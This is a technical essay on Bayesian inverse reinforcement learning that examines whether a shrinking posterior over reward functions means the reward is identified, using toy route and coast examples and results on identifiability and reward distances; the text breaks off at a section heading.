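# Does a narrowing posterior over reward functions show that the reward has been identified?

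## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or output, and IRL assumes that the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, but control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as "inverse optimal control". Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together. The Bayesian form of IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. This distribution usually narrows as data come in, which sometimes, but not always, means that the true reward is being identified.

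The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An optimal policy has the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. IRL also relies heavily on the optimal Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

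Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that does well under it. In chess the reward is easy to write down (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust take from the robotics literature. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), people demonstrate what they want, and an algorithm looks for a reward that would explain their behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The fitted reward captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

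An inferred reward can be used to predict behaviour under new conditions, which a copy of past behaviour can't do. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so has little record of how people behave under a low one. The economists inferred buyers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under tax rates that Denmark had not tried. These predictions depend heavily on having the right reward, since two rewards that predict the same behaviour under the old tax may predict different behaviour under a new one.

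### Why a single best estimate was not enough

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem and explained why it is hard. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. To select a single reward, they added a heuristic that prefers the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. The choice of reward then comes from the heuristic rather than the behaviour, which would have been the same under many other rewards.

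Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small example of the same difficulty. An agent moves among four states. From s1, its preferred action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. From every other state, the agent heads back towards s1. The reward may be at s1, or it may be at s2 or s3, with the agent returning to s1 only to get there. All three explanations fit the behaviour, so a method that reports only one discards the other two without evidence.

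Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty about the reward. Several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well, even in the limit of many demonstrations. Any real set of demonstrations is also finite, which adds ordinary statistical uncertainty. More data of the same sort reduces only the statistical uncertainty. A distribution over rewards shows both kinds, which a single estimate hides, but it combines them in one spread.

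### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Ramachandran and Amir's proposal was to treat the agent's actions as evidence in the usual Bayesian way. It needs two ingredients.

The first is a prior, the probability distribution over reward functions before seeing the data. They suggested a uniform prior for someone with no opinion about the reward, and a normal or Laplacian prior, peaked at zero, for problems in which most states carry negligible reward. For planning problems, in which only a few goal states matter, they suggested a Beta distribution that concentrates probability at the low and high ends.

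The second ingredient is a demonstrator model, the assumed link from reward to behaviour. It gives the likelihood: how probable the observed actions would be if a particular reward were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward and that its policy doesn't change over time. Given the reward, each observed action then counts as an independent piece of evidence, and the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its parts. Bayes' theorem does the rest:

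P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the observed actions. One reward function gains probability relative to another when it makes those actions more likely.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Bayesian model with a Laplacian prior. The heuristic that algorithm uses to choose a single reward is therefore an implicit prior. Making the prior explicit lets anyone examine and dispute it, but the inference still depends on it.

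They tested the method on simulated problems with 10 to 1000 states, where its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of the earlier algorithm. For a problem with 16 states, they also collected the generated rewards that had led the simulated agent to the same trajectory and compared them with samples from the posterior. The two sets looked much alike. This is a good test, and it was possible because the experimenters had generated the rewards themselves. For a real person or language model, there is usually no such set of rewards to compare against.

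### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

The demonstrator model that Ramachandran and Amir chose has become the standard one. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in state s. Physicists will recognise the Boltzmann distribution, and people in the field call an agent of this kind "Boltzmann-rational". Better actions are more likely, but worse ones still happen. The coefficient β sets how much more likely. Suppose that there are two actions with values 3 and 1. At β = 1 the agent takes the better one 88% of the time; at β = 0.1, 55% of the time. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows without limit it never errs. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,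 take β as known, and remark that this is usual in the literature. For a human being it is quite a strong thing to know.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for using the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose an agent settles for "good enough", so that its expected reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Of all the choice distributions with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least further structure. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

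Jeon and colleagues also show that the formula applies to many kinds of behaviour, because it needs only a set of options and a choice among them. In a demonstration, the options are all the things the person could have done. When someone switches a robot off, the other option was to leave it running, so the choice is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence about the reward, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

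The case with exactly two options matters most for what follows. The person sees A and B and picks one, and the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(A over B) = σ(β (R(A) − R(B)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin toss; as the gap widens, the choice approaches certainty. The model is now the default for training reward models from human comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that developers use to fit language models to people's preferences, as *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) notes.

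With a finite β, neither model gives any choice zero probability, so no observation can eliminate a reward function. Observations only make some rewards less probable than others. Eliminating a reward would require an infallible chooser. Jeon and colleagues point out that, in that case, each comparison divides the space of linear rewards with a hyperplane and discards everything on the wrong side. People often describe Bayesian reward inference in these terms ("the data ruled it out"), which is harmless enough as shorthand.

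### Updating by rounds

Data usually arrive in rounds. Each round is one batch of demonstrations or answers, and the posterior after it becomes the prior for the next. If the calculation is exact and the choices are independent given the reward, batching doesn't affect the final posterior, so two rounds of ten comparisons give the same result as one round of the same twenty.

Rounds are useful because the learner can choose what to ask next. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot shows a person a few possible movements, the person picks a favourite, and the robot updates its distribution over the person's reward before asking a new question. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues also use rounds, but their learner asks for demonstrations. In their illustration, the learner knows the layout of a small grid but not the penalties for stepping in mud, water or lava. In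 each round, it works out which starting square would make an expert's next walk most informative about those three penalties, and asks for a walk from there.

In work of this kind, researchers choose questions to narrow the posterior. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, pick each query to remove as much volume as possible from the space of candidate rewards. When learning the reward is the aim, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues minimise the entropy of the final posterior, which is one measure of how spread out it is. They have good reason to do so, because minimising that entropy is equivalent, in expectation, to maximising the log of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward. But that expectation assumes that the true reward was drawn from the prior and that the expert chooses according to the demonstrator model.

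### Two routes

A toy case is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. A person chooses between two routes across a city. Each route has a speed and a degree of quiet, and the reward is a weighted sum:

R(route) = θ₁ × speed + θ₂ × quiet

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown, and finding the reward means finding them. Linear rewards like this one are common. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used them with driving in mind, and Bıyık and colleagues use them for robots. Choosing a route is a single step with nothing after it, so the Q-value equals the reward.

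The two weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, so before any data, a preference for speed is as probable as an aversion to it, and the same is true of quiet. The demonstrator model is Bradley–Terry with β = 1.

Suppose every choice so far has been between a new bypass and an old road through the centre, and the bypass is always one unit faster and one unit quieter. The feature difference, bypass minus old road, is then always (1, 1), so the person takes the bypass with probability σ(θ₁ + θ₂).

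Suppose the person takes the bypass. Someone with weights (1, 1), who likes both speed and quiet, would do so with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.12 for someone with weights (−1, −1), who dislikes both, and 0.5 for someone with weights (1, −1), who likes speed as much as they dislike quiet. The prior gave all three weight vectors the same density, so after one choice the first is about seven times as probable as the second and not quite twice as probable as the third. After five such choices, the ratios are roughly 22,000 and 17. The distribution has moved and narrowed because the choices are more probable under some weights than others.

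### The argument

The inference that people draw from a posterior like this one has three steps:

1. The posterior narrowed.
2. It narrowed because the data ruled out rival rewards.
3. What remains is the true reward, or one equivalent to it.

Two reward functions are equivalent for a given kind of data if all observations of that kind have the same probability under both, so no amount of that data could distinguish them.

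*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest statement of the inference, or at least of its first half. The paper applies Bayesian IRL in rounds to the outputs of language models, and says that a steady fall in its measure of spread provides "concrete evidence that non-identifiability is being reduced". Non-identifiability means that several rewards explain the same behaviour. The audit also relies on further tests of the inferred reward.

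The argument has some merit. Under the assumptions of Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, with the right prior and the right demonstrator model, a narrower posterior does on average put more probability on the true reward function. But step 1 is a fact about a computed distribution, step 2 is a claim about what caused it, and step 3 is a claim about the agent, so each inference needs support that the previous step doesn't provide. The following sections test the inferences from step 1 to step 2 and from step 2 to step 3.

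Bou and colleagues want auditors and regulators to be able to verify what a language model is "truly trying to achieve", but an auditor who mistakes a narrow posterior for an identified objective may approve a system with a different objective. The same mistake matters for an assistant that acts on the preferences it has inferred. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues present Bayesian IRL as a way to put into practice three principles from Russell: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask, or to defer to the person in charge. If the posterior narrows for the wrong reason, the machine loses that incentive without having learned what the person wants.

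## What narrowing is and how it is measured

A posterior over reward functions narrows when some measure of its spread falls. There are several such measures, and on the same data one can fall steeply while another hardly changes. A posterior can also narrow around a reward far from the true one. Contraction is a stronger property, defined in *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) as the posterior concentrating at the true value as more samples arrive. Mandyam, Li and colleagues offer what they call the first guarantee of this kind for Bayesian IRL, but under it the posterior concentrates on the whole equivalence class of the true reward. Bou and colleagues also use the phrase "posterior contraction", but they measure a fall in spread.

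### Two hundred near-even choices

The two-route example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the person faces the same choice between the bypass and the old road 200 times, and the choices split about evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means that θ₁ + θ₂ is close to zero, so the person either likes speed about as much as they dislike quiet, or dislikes speed about as much as they like quiet.

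The width of the posterior follows from the curvature of its logarithm at the peak. Near the peak, the posterior is approximately normal, and its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the curvature. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to every entry of the curvature matrix, where p is the probability of taking the bypass. Here p is about 1/2, so each comparison adds 1/4 and 200 of them add 50. The prior contributes the identity matrix, because each weight started with variance 1:

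Σ⁻¹ = [1 0; 0 1] + 50 × [1 1; 1 1]

The curvature along the unit vector in which both weights rise together is 1 + 2 × 50 = 101, so the variance in that direction has fallen from 1 to 1/101. The comparisons add no curvature in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls, so the variance there is still 1.

The curvature p(1 − p) is the same whichever route the person takes. Someone who chose by coin toss 200 times would produce the same posterior as someone whose love of speed exactly cancels a dislike of quiet.

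### The log-determinant

The determinant of a covariance matrix is the product of the variances along its independent directions, so its logarithm is a sum:

log det Σ = ln v₁ + ln v₂ + … + ln v_d

For the routes this is ln(1/101) + ln 1 = −ln 101, or about −4.6. Before the first choice it was 0.

Bou and colleagues use the log-determinant as their main measure of narrowing. It is a natural choice, because for a normal distribution it fixes the differential entropy, the continuous version of Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

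H = ½ log det Σ + (d/2) ln(2πe)

The second term depends only on d, the number of weights, so when the log-determinant falls by 4.6, entropy falls by 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces this way of valuing data to Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that experimenters judge an experiment by its expected gain in Shannon information. For linear problems with a normal prior and normal noise, *A brief note on the Bayesian D-optimality criterion* (2022) gives this expected gain as half the fall in the log-determinant.

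The log-determinant answers the question of how much information the data have added about all the weights taken together. It doesn't show how that information is distributed. *On Bayesian A- and D-optimal experimental designs in infinite dimensions* (2014) breaks the gain into parts:

gain ≈ ½ [ln(1 + λ₁) + ln(1 + λ₂) + …]

where λᵢ is the precision that the data add in direction i, relative to the precision of the prior. For the routes, the two values are 100 and 0. The untouched direction contributes ln 1 = 0, so it neither helps nor hurts, and the settled direction can drive the total down for ever. After 20,000 near-even choices between the same two roads, the log-determinant would be about −9.2, and the variance along the other direction would still be 1.

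The log-determinant is a sum over directions, so it also depends on how many directions there are. For a reward with ten features, cutting the variance of each weight by a factor of a million lowers the log-determinant by 138. For a reward with 2,000 features, cutting each variance by only 10% lowers it by 211, although nobody has learned much about any single weight.

The log-determinant also depends on the units of the features. If someone measures speed in units a tenth of the size, every speed becomes ten times larger, and the weight that expresses the same preference becomes ten times smaller. The weight's variance falls by a factor of 100, and the log-determinant falls by ln 100, or 4.6. The change of units alone lowers the log-determinant as much as 200 choices did. Reporting the fall from prior to posterior, instead of the posterior's level, removes this effect if the analyst also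 converts the prior to the new units, but it doesn't remove the effect of the number of features.

For these reasons, log-determinants from different models can't be compared. Bou and colleagues report −897 for Llama-3.2-1B and −1285 for Llama-3.1-8B on the same toxicity task, and take the difference as evidence that rewards become more identifiable as models grow. But the features come from each model's own internal representations, so the two posteriors cover different sets of weights. If the larger model supplied twice as many features, the same average log-variance per feature would give −1794, so −1285 would mean its posterior was wider on average per feature. On their helpfulness task, the log-determinant fell from −778 for the smaller model to −1184 for the larger, while accuracy on pairs rose from 0.725 to 0.729. Comparing rounds within one model, with the features and the original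 prior fixed, is much more reasonable.

### Variances, intervals and volume

The marginal variance of a weight is its variance when the other weights are free to take any value. It measures how well we know that weight. For θ₁ it is the average of the variances along the two directions, ½ (1/101 + 1), or about 0.5. The 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, has shrunk from ±1.96 to ±1.39. After 200 choices we still can't tell whether the person likes speed, and no number of further choices between these two roads would bring the variance below 0.5.

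Marginal variances have the opposite weakness to the log-determinant, because they don't show how the data constrain the weights jointly. The two weights now have a correlation of −0.98, so learning one would almost determine the other, but their separate intervals don't show this.

*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) lists three summaries of the covariance matrix that designers of experiments try to minimise: the trace, which is the sum of the variances; the determinant; and the largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the least-known direction. For the routes, the trace falls from 2 to 1.01 and the determinant from 1 to 0.0099, but the largest eigenvalue stays at 1. An auditor checking whether the data have left anything undetermined should probably report the largest eigenvalue, with the same caution about units.

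Volume is the most intuitive measure. If the chooser never makes mistakes, it is the size of the set of rewards consistent with the answers. With noisy choices, the nearest equivalent is the size of the smallest region that contains, for example, 95% of the posterior. For the routes, this region shrinks from a disc with an area of 18.8 to an ellipse with an area of 1.9. The ellipse is 90% smaller, but it is exactly as long as the disc was wide. The area is proportional to the square root of the determinant so, like the determinant, it can miss a flat direction. Volume can also be a poor guide to choosing questions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options gets the best possible score for volume removal, even though its answer carries no information.

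### Uncertainty about the next answer

Another approach is to ask how uncertain the next answer is, and why. Let y be the person's answer to a particular question and D the data so far. Then

H[y | D] = E[H[y | θ]] + I(θ; y | D)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about the answer. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the reward exactly, because the person's choices are noisy. The last term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the reward and the answer, which equals the expected fall in the posterior's entropy once the answer arrives. Bou and colleagues use this split alongside the log-determinant.

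If we ask the person to choose between the bypass and the old road once more, each answer has a probability of about 1/2. The total uncertainty is as high as it can be for a question with two options, but less than half a percent of it is epistemic, so asking would teach us almost nothing. If we instead offer a choice between a country lane and a motorway that is one unit faster and one unit noisier, each answer again has a probability of 1/2, but about 22% of the uncertainty is epistemic, exactly as it was before the first of the 200 choices.

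Total uncertainty alone can't distinguish these cases. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid that has a "jail" square where all actions are equivalent. One earlier method collects demonstrations wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict, so it chooses the jail every time and learns nothing.

Mutual information can also miss uncertainty about the reward, because it is calculated for a particular question. An analyst who tracked it on held-out choices between the bypass and the old road would see it drop from 22% of the total to almost nothing, and could easily conclude that the reward had been identified.

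### The cost of acting on the posterior

Often nobody needs the reward itself, only a good decision. The regret of a policy π under a reward R is the value it gives up compared with the best policy:

regret(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Since R is uncertain, the posterior gives a distribution over regret. The 95% value at risk is the level that regret has a 5% probability of exceeding. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues use this to set a standard for an adequate policy, whose regret must be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

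Suppose an assistant has to choose a route for the person. After the 200 choices, the value at risk in picking the bypass over the old road has fallen from 2.3 to 0.23, but the value at risk in picking the motorway over the country lane is still 2.3. If the assistant will only ever have to choose between the bypass and the old road, only the 0.23 matters, and not knowing the separate weights does little harm.

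Bajgar, Gould and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments. They gave every square of a 10 × 10 grid a random reward but let the agent start from only two squares. A learner that chose queries to reduce uncertainty about regret reached a true regret of zero by step 50. A learner that chose queries to reduce the entropy of the reward posterior had higher regret, partly because it could use queries to learn about rewards that didn't affect the policy. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two learners did about equally well on both measures.

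Posterior regret depends on which decisions the analyst considers. Its probabilities also come from the posterior, so a posterior concentrated on the wrong reward will give a wrong estimate of regret with little apparent uncertainty.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Variance counts every difference between two reward functions, but many differences don't affect how policies rank. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which picks a function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains reward when it enters a state with high Φ and loses that gain when it leaves, so the total added over a whole run depends only on the starting state.

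Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the ordinary distance between two rewards can mislead about how similarly they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far away but leaves its ranking of all policies unchanged, while a very small reward is close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. The route posterior contains pairs of the second kind, such as the weights (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which are close together but lead to opposite choices about the motorway.

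What we need is a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different objects, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends for exactly this reason. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which works in two stages. The first removes any potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

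C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Whatever Φ adds to the first term, the expectation takes away. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 between equivalent rewards and 1 between opposite ones. On a 3 × 3 grid, Gleave and colleagues find a distance of 0 between a reward that is zero on most moves and one that gives feedback everywhere, though the two look very different. Two other rewards have a distance of 0.27. The same path is optimal under both if every move succeeds, but if the agent can slip, the best path under one of them takes a detour to avoid a cliff.

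Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of optimising one reward instead of the other, provided that the distance is measured on transitions that include those the resulting policies would visit. They use a reward called Mirage to show how this condition can fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward is 0.00005 on an expert's movements but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movements. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 on average, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the first stage of EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

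STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also ignores changes that shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's expected reward. It then divides each standardised reward by its size and takes an ordinary distance between the results. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. EPIC guarantees neither bound when regret is measured against the gap between the best and worst policies. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. STARC is harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimates correctly placed two equivalent rewards closer together than two opposite ones, but the distances were 0.90 and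 1.71, and the first should have been zero.

Both distances compare two reward functions, so averaging the distance over many pairs drawn from the posterior measures the posterior's spread. A choice of route is a single step with no shaping to remove, so EPIC reduces to its second stage. Suppose that speed and quiet vary independently and equally across the city's routes. The average distance between two draws is then 0.64 under the prior and 0.57 after the 200 choices. This is a fall of only about a ninth, although the 95% region lost nine-tenths of its area. With unlimited choices between the same two roads, the average would approach 0.5. The posterior would be split evenly between rewards that favor speed and penalize quiet and rewards that do the reverse, so two draws would be equally likely to agree or to contradict each other. In larger problems, sampling noise would inflate the average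 distance, so it needs a baseline, such as the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself.

### Narrow, centred, well covered, identifiable

Even a well-chosen measure of spread shows only that a posterior is narrow, which anyone can check from the calculation without knowing the true reward. A strong enough prior is narrow before any data arrive.

The posterior is centred on the person's real weights for some values of those weights but not for others. Suppose the real weights are (2, −2), a strong liking for speed and an equally strong dislike of quiet. The person's choices between the bypass and the old road split evenly, so the posterior is centred near (0, 0). This centre matches the true sum of the weights, which is 0, but the interval for θ₁ runs from about −1.39 to 1.39 and excludes the true value of 2.

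Coverage is how often a procedure's interval contains the true value over many datasets. If we repeated the 200 choices many times with this person, the 95% interval for θ₁ would miss the true value almost every time. For someone with weights (1, −1), it would contain the true value almost every time, and over a population whose weights follow the prior, it would do so 95% of the time. The stated 95% can therefore be right on average over the population but far off for a particular person. Good coverage doesn't require learning anything from the choices, since the interval of ±1.96 from before the first choice also covers 95% of that population.

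Identifiability is defined without reference to a posterior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. If the true reward is R*, the best a learner can do is find the set of rewards R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward in that set gives the same result in the intended use. For choices between the bypass and the old road, f depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, so the sum is identifiable but the separate weights are not. If the person also chooses between the motorway and the lane, both weights are identifiable under the model, even though the posterior is still wide after a single answer to each question. If the model of how the person chooses is wrong, the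 posterior can narrow around the wrong value of a weight that the right model would have identified.

Bou and colleagues write that the volume of the posterior "directly quantifies the degree of non-identifiability". In the route example, going from 200 to 20,000 choices between the same two roads would shrink that volume by another factor of ten, but the set of weights that fit those choices equally well would stay the same size.

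## Which reward functions behaviour can tell apart

The kind of data and the demonstrator model determine which reward functions fit the data equally well, however many observations we collect. Identifiability is therefore a property of the model and the data source together, not of a particular dataset or posterior, and we can often work it out before collecting any data.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates two problems that IRL usually combines. The first is estimating the agent's policy and the transition probabilities, which an observer can do by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state and where each action leads. If the agent keeps returning to every state and trying every action there, these frequencies converge to the true values. The second is inversion, which means finding the reward functions that could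 have produced a policy when that policy and the transition probabilities are known exactly. More data of the same kind helps only with estimation, because inversion already takes the policy and transition probabilities as given.

### How different rewards produce the same behaviour

The ambiguity is worst for an agent that always acts optimally. Ng and Russell's zero reward is consistent with anything such an agent does, and so is any other constant reward. Even if each state has only one optimal action, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others reproduces the behaviour exactly. Multiplying every reward by ten also doesn't change what the agent does.

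A Boltzmann agent's behaviour reveals more, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. A constant reward would make it act at random, so a steady preference for some actions is evidence against one. But adding the same constant to every reward still doesn't change its behaviour, because every action's value rises by the same amount.

Neither agent's behaviour provides any information about the reward in states it can't reach. An agent that never errs also avoids states it could reach but has no reason to visit. Skalse and colleagues, in their work on partial identifiability, show that the rewards in those avoided states can vary widely, as long as visiting them doesn't become worthwhile.

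Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, is harder to notice. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies of every Markov decision process. It also preserves the behaviour of a Boltzmann agent, because it lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between Q-values.

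A small example shows how different two such rewards can look. Each day, a person in town or at the coast either stays there or travels to the other place. The discount factor is 0.5, so tomorrow counts half as much as today. Under the coast reward, staying at the coast for a day is worth 2 and a day of travel is worth −1. Under the trip reward, travelling to the coast is worth 1, travelling back is worth −5, and staying in either place is worth 0.

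| Action | Coast reward | Trip reward | Q under coast reward | Q under trip reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Travel to the coast | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at the coast | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Travel back to town | −1 | −5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

In town, travelling is worth 0.5 more than staying under both rewards, so with β = 1 the person sets out 62% of the time. At the coast, staying is worth 4.5 more than leaving under both, so they stay 99% of the time. The trip reward is the coast reward after shaping, with a potential of 0 in town and 4 at the coast. Under the coast reward, the person enjoys the sea and dislikes driving, while under the trip reward they enjoy the drive out, get nothing from the sea and dread the drive home. We can't learn which description is right from any record of where this person spends their days, however long it is.

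### Every value function yields a reward

Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable for an entropy-regularised agent in one environment. Such an agent receives a bonus at every step, proportional to the entropy of its action probabilities, on top of its reward. Its optimal policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, except that the Q-values include the future bonuses. If 1/β is the weight on the bonus, the policy satisfies

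(1/β) ln π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s)

where v(s) is the value of being in state s and the expectation is over the next state. Observation fixes the left-hand side. On the right, the reward and the value function are both unknown, so we can choose any number we like for v in each state and solve for the reward:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Cao and colleagues prove that, for every choice of v, an agent with the resulting reward has exactly the observed policy and has v as its value function. For the value function, they look at the states where the agent's true value differs most from v in each direction, and show that discounting forces both differences to be zero.

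Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n remain undetermined. The example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers, the potentials of the town and the coast.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability, divided by β. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. For the person in the example, it gives −0.47 for travelling to the coast, −0.97 for staying in town, −0.01 for staying at the coast and −4.51 for leaving it. An entropy-regularised agent with these rewards would match the person's behaviour perfectly, even though the rewards are only a restatement of that behaviour. So accurate prediction of further behaviour in the same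 environment is very weak evidence that an inferred reward is the true one.

Cao and colleagues work with finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends their result to continuous states and actions, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and rewards that may change from step to step. Two rewards give an entropy-regularised agent the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes to events that have probability zero. Such an agent gives every action some probability, so which events have probability zero depends on the starting point and the environment, not on the reward.

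They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the flat directions, those in which the loss has zero curvature, are the same whatever the true weights are. In the route example, any change that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount is flat for every possible person. An analyst who knows the features and the environment can therefore compute the flat directions before seeing any demonstrations, by evaluating the curvature at arbitrary weights.

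A direction with a little curvature is identifiable, but learning it may take a lot of data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the squared error of the estimated weights, with the squared error in each direction multiplied by its curvature. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, so guaranteeing the same precision in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature takes about a hundred times as many trajectories.

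### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues do this analysis for many data sources, assuming in each case unlimited data and a correct demonstrator model.

| Data source | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of an agent that never errs | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann or entropy-regularised agent | Potential shaping; shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep its expected reward |
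| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero; rewards of impossible transitions |

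Shaping changes the total reward over a fragment of n steps by γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). Over a whole trajectory, only the start term is left, and it cancels in any comparison if all starting states have the same potential. The end term remains in a fragment, so comparisons of fragments can reveal shaping even when comparisons of whole trajectories can't.

We could show the person two single days, one spent travelling to the coast and one spent in town, and ask which they prefer. With β = 1, they pick the journey 27% of the time under the coast reward and 73% under the trip reward, so repeating the question would eventually tell the two rewards apart, which watching the person never could. But this works only if the person judges each day by itself. If they also consider where each day leads, their answers will follow the Q-values, and they will pick the journey 62% of the time under both rewards.

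Anything we compute from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source itself, so if the Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, a policy derived from it is too. Some pairs of sources can't be ranked in this ordering, because each rules out reward functions that the other doesn't. For example, Q-values rule out shaping but not shifts of reward between the outcomes of an action, while the total rewards of whole episodes rule out those shifts but allow some shaping. Combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either has alone.

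### Temperature and scale

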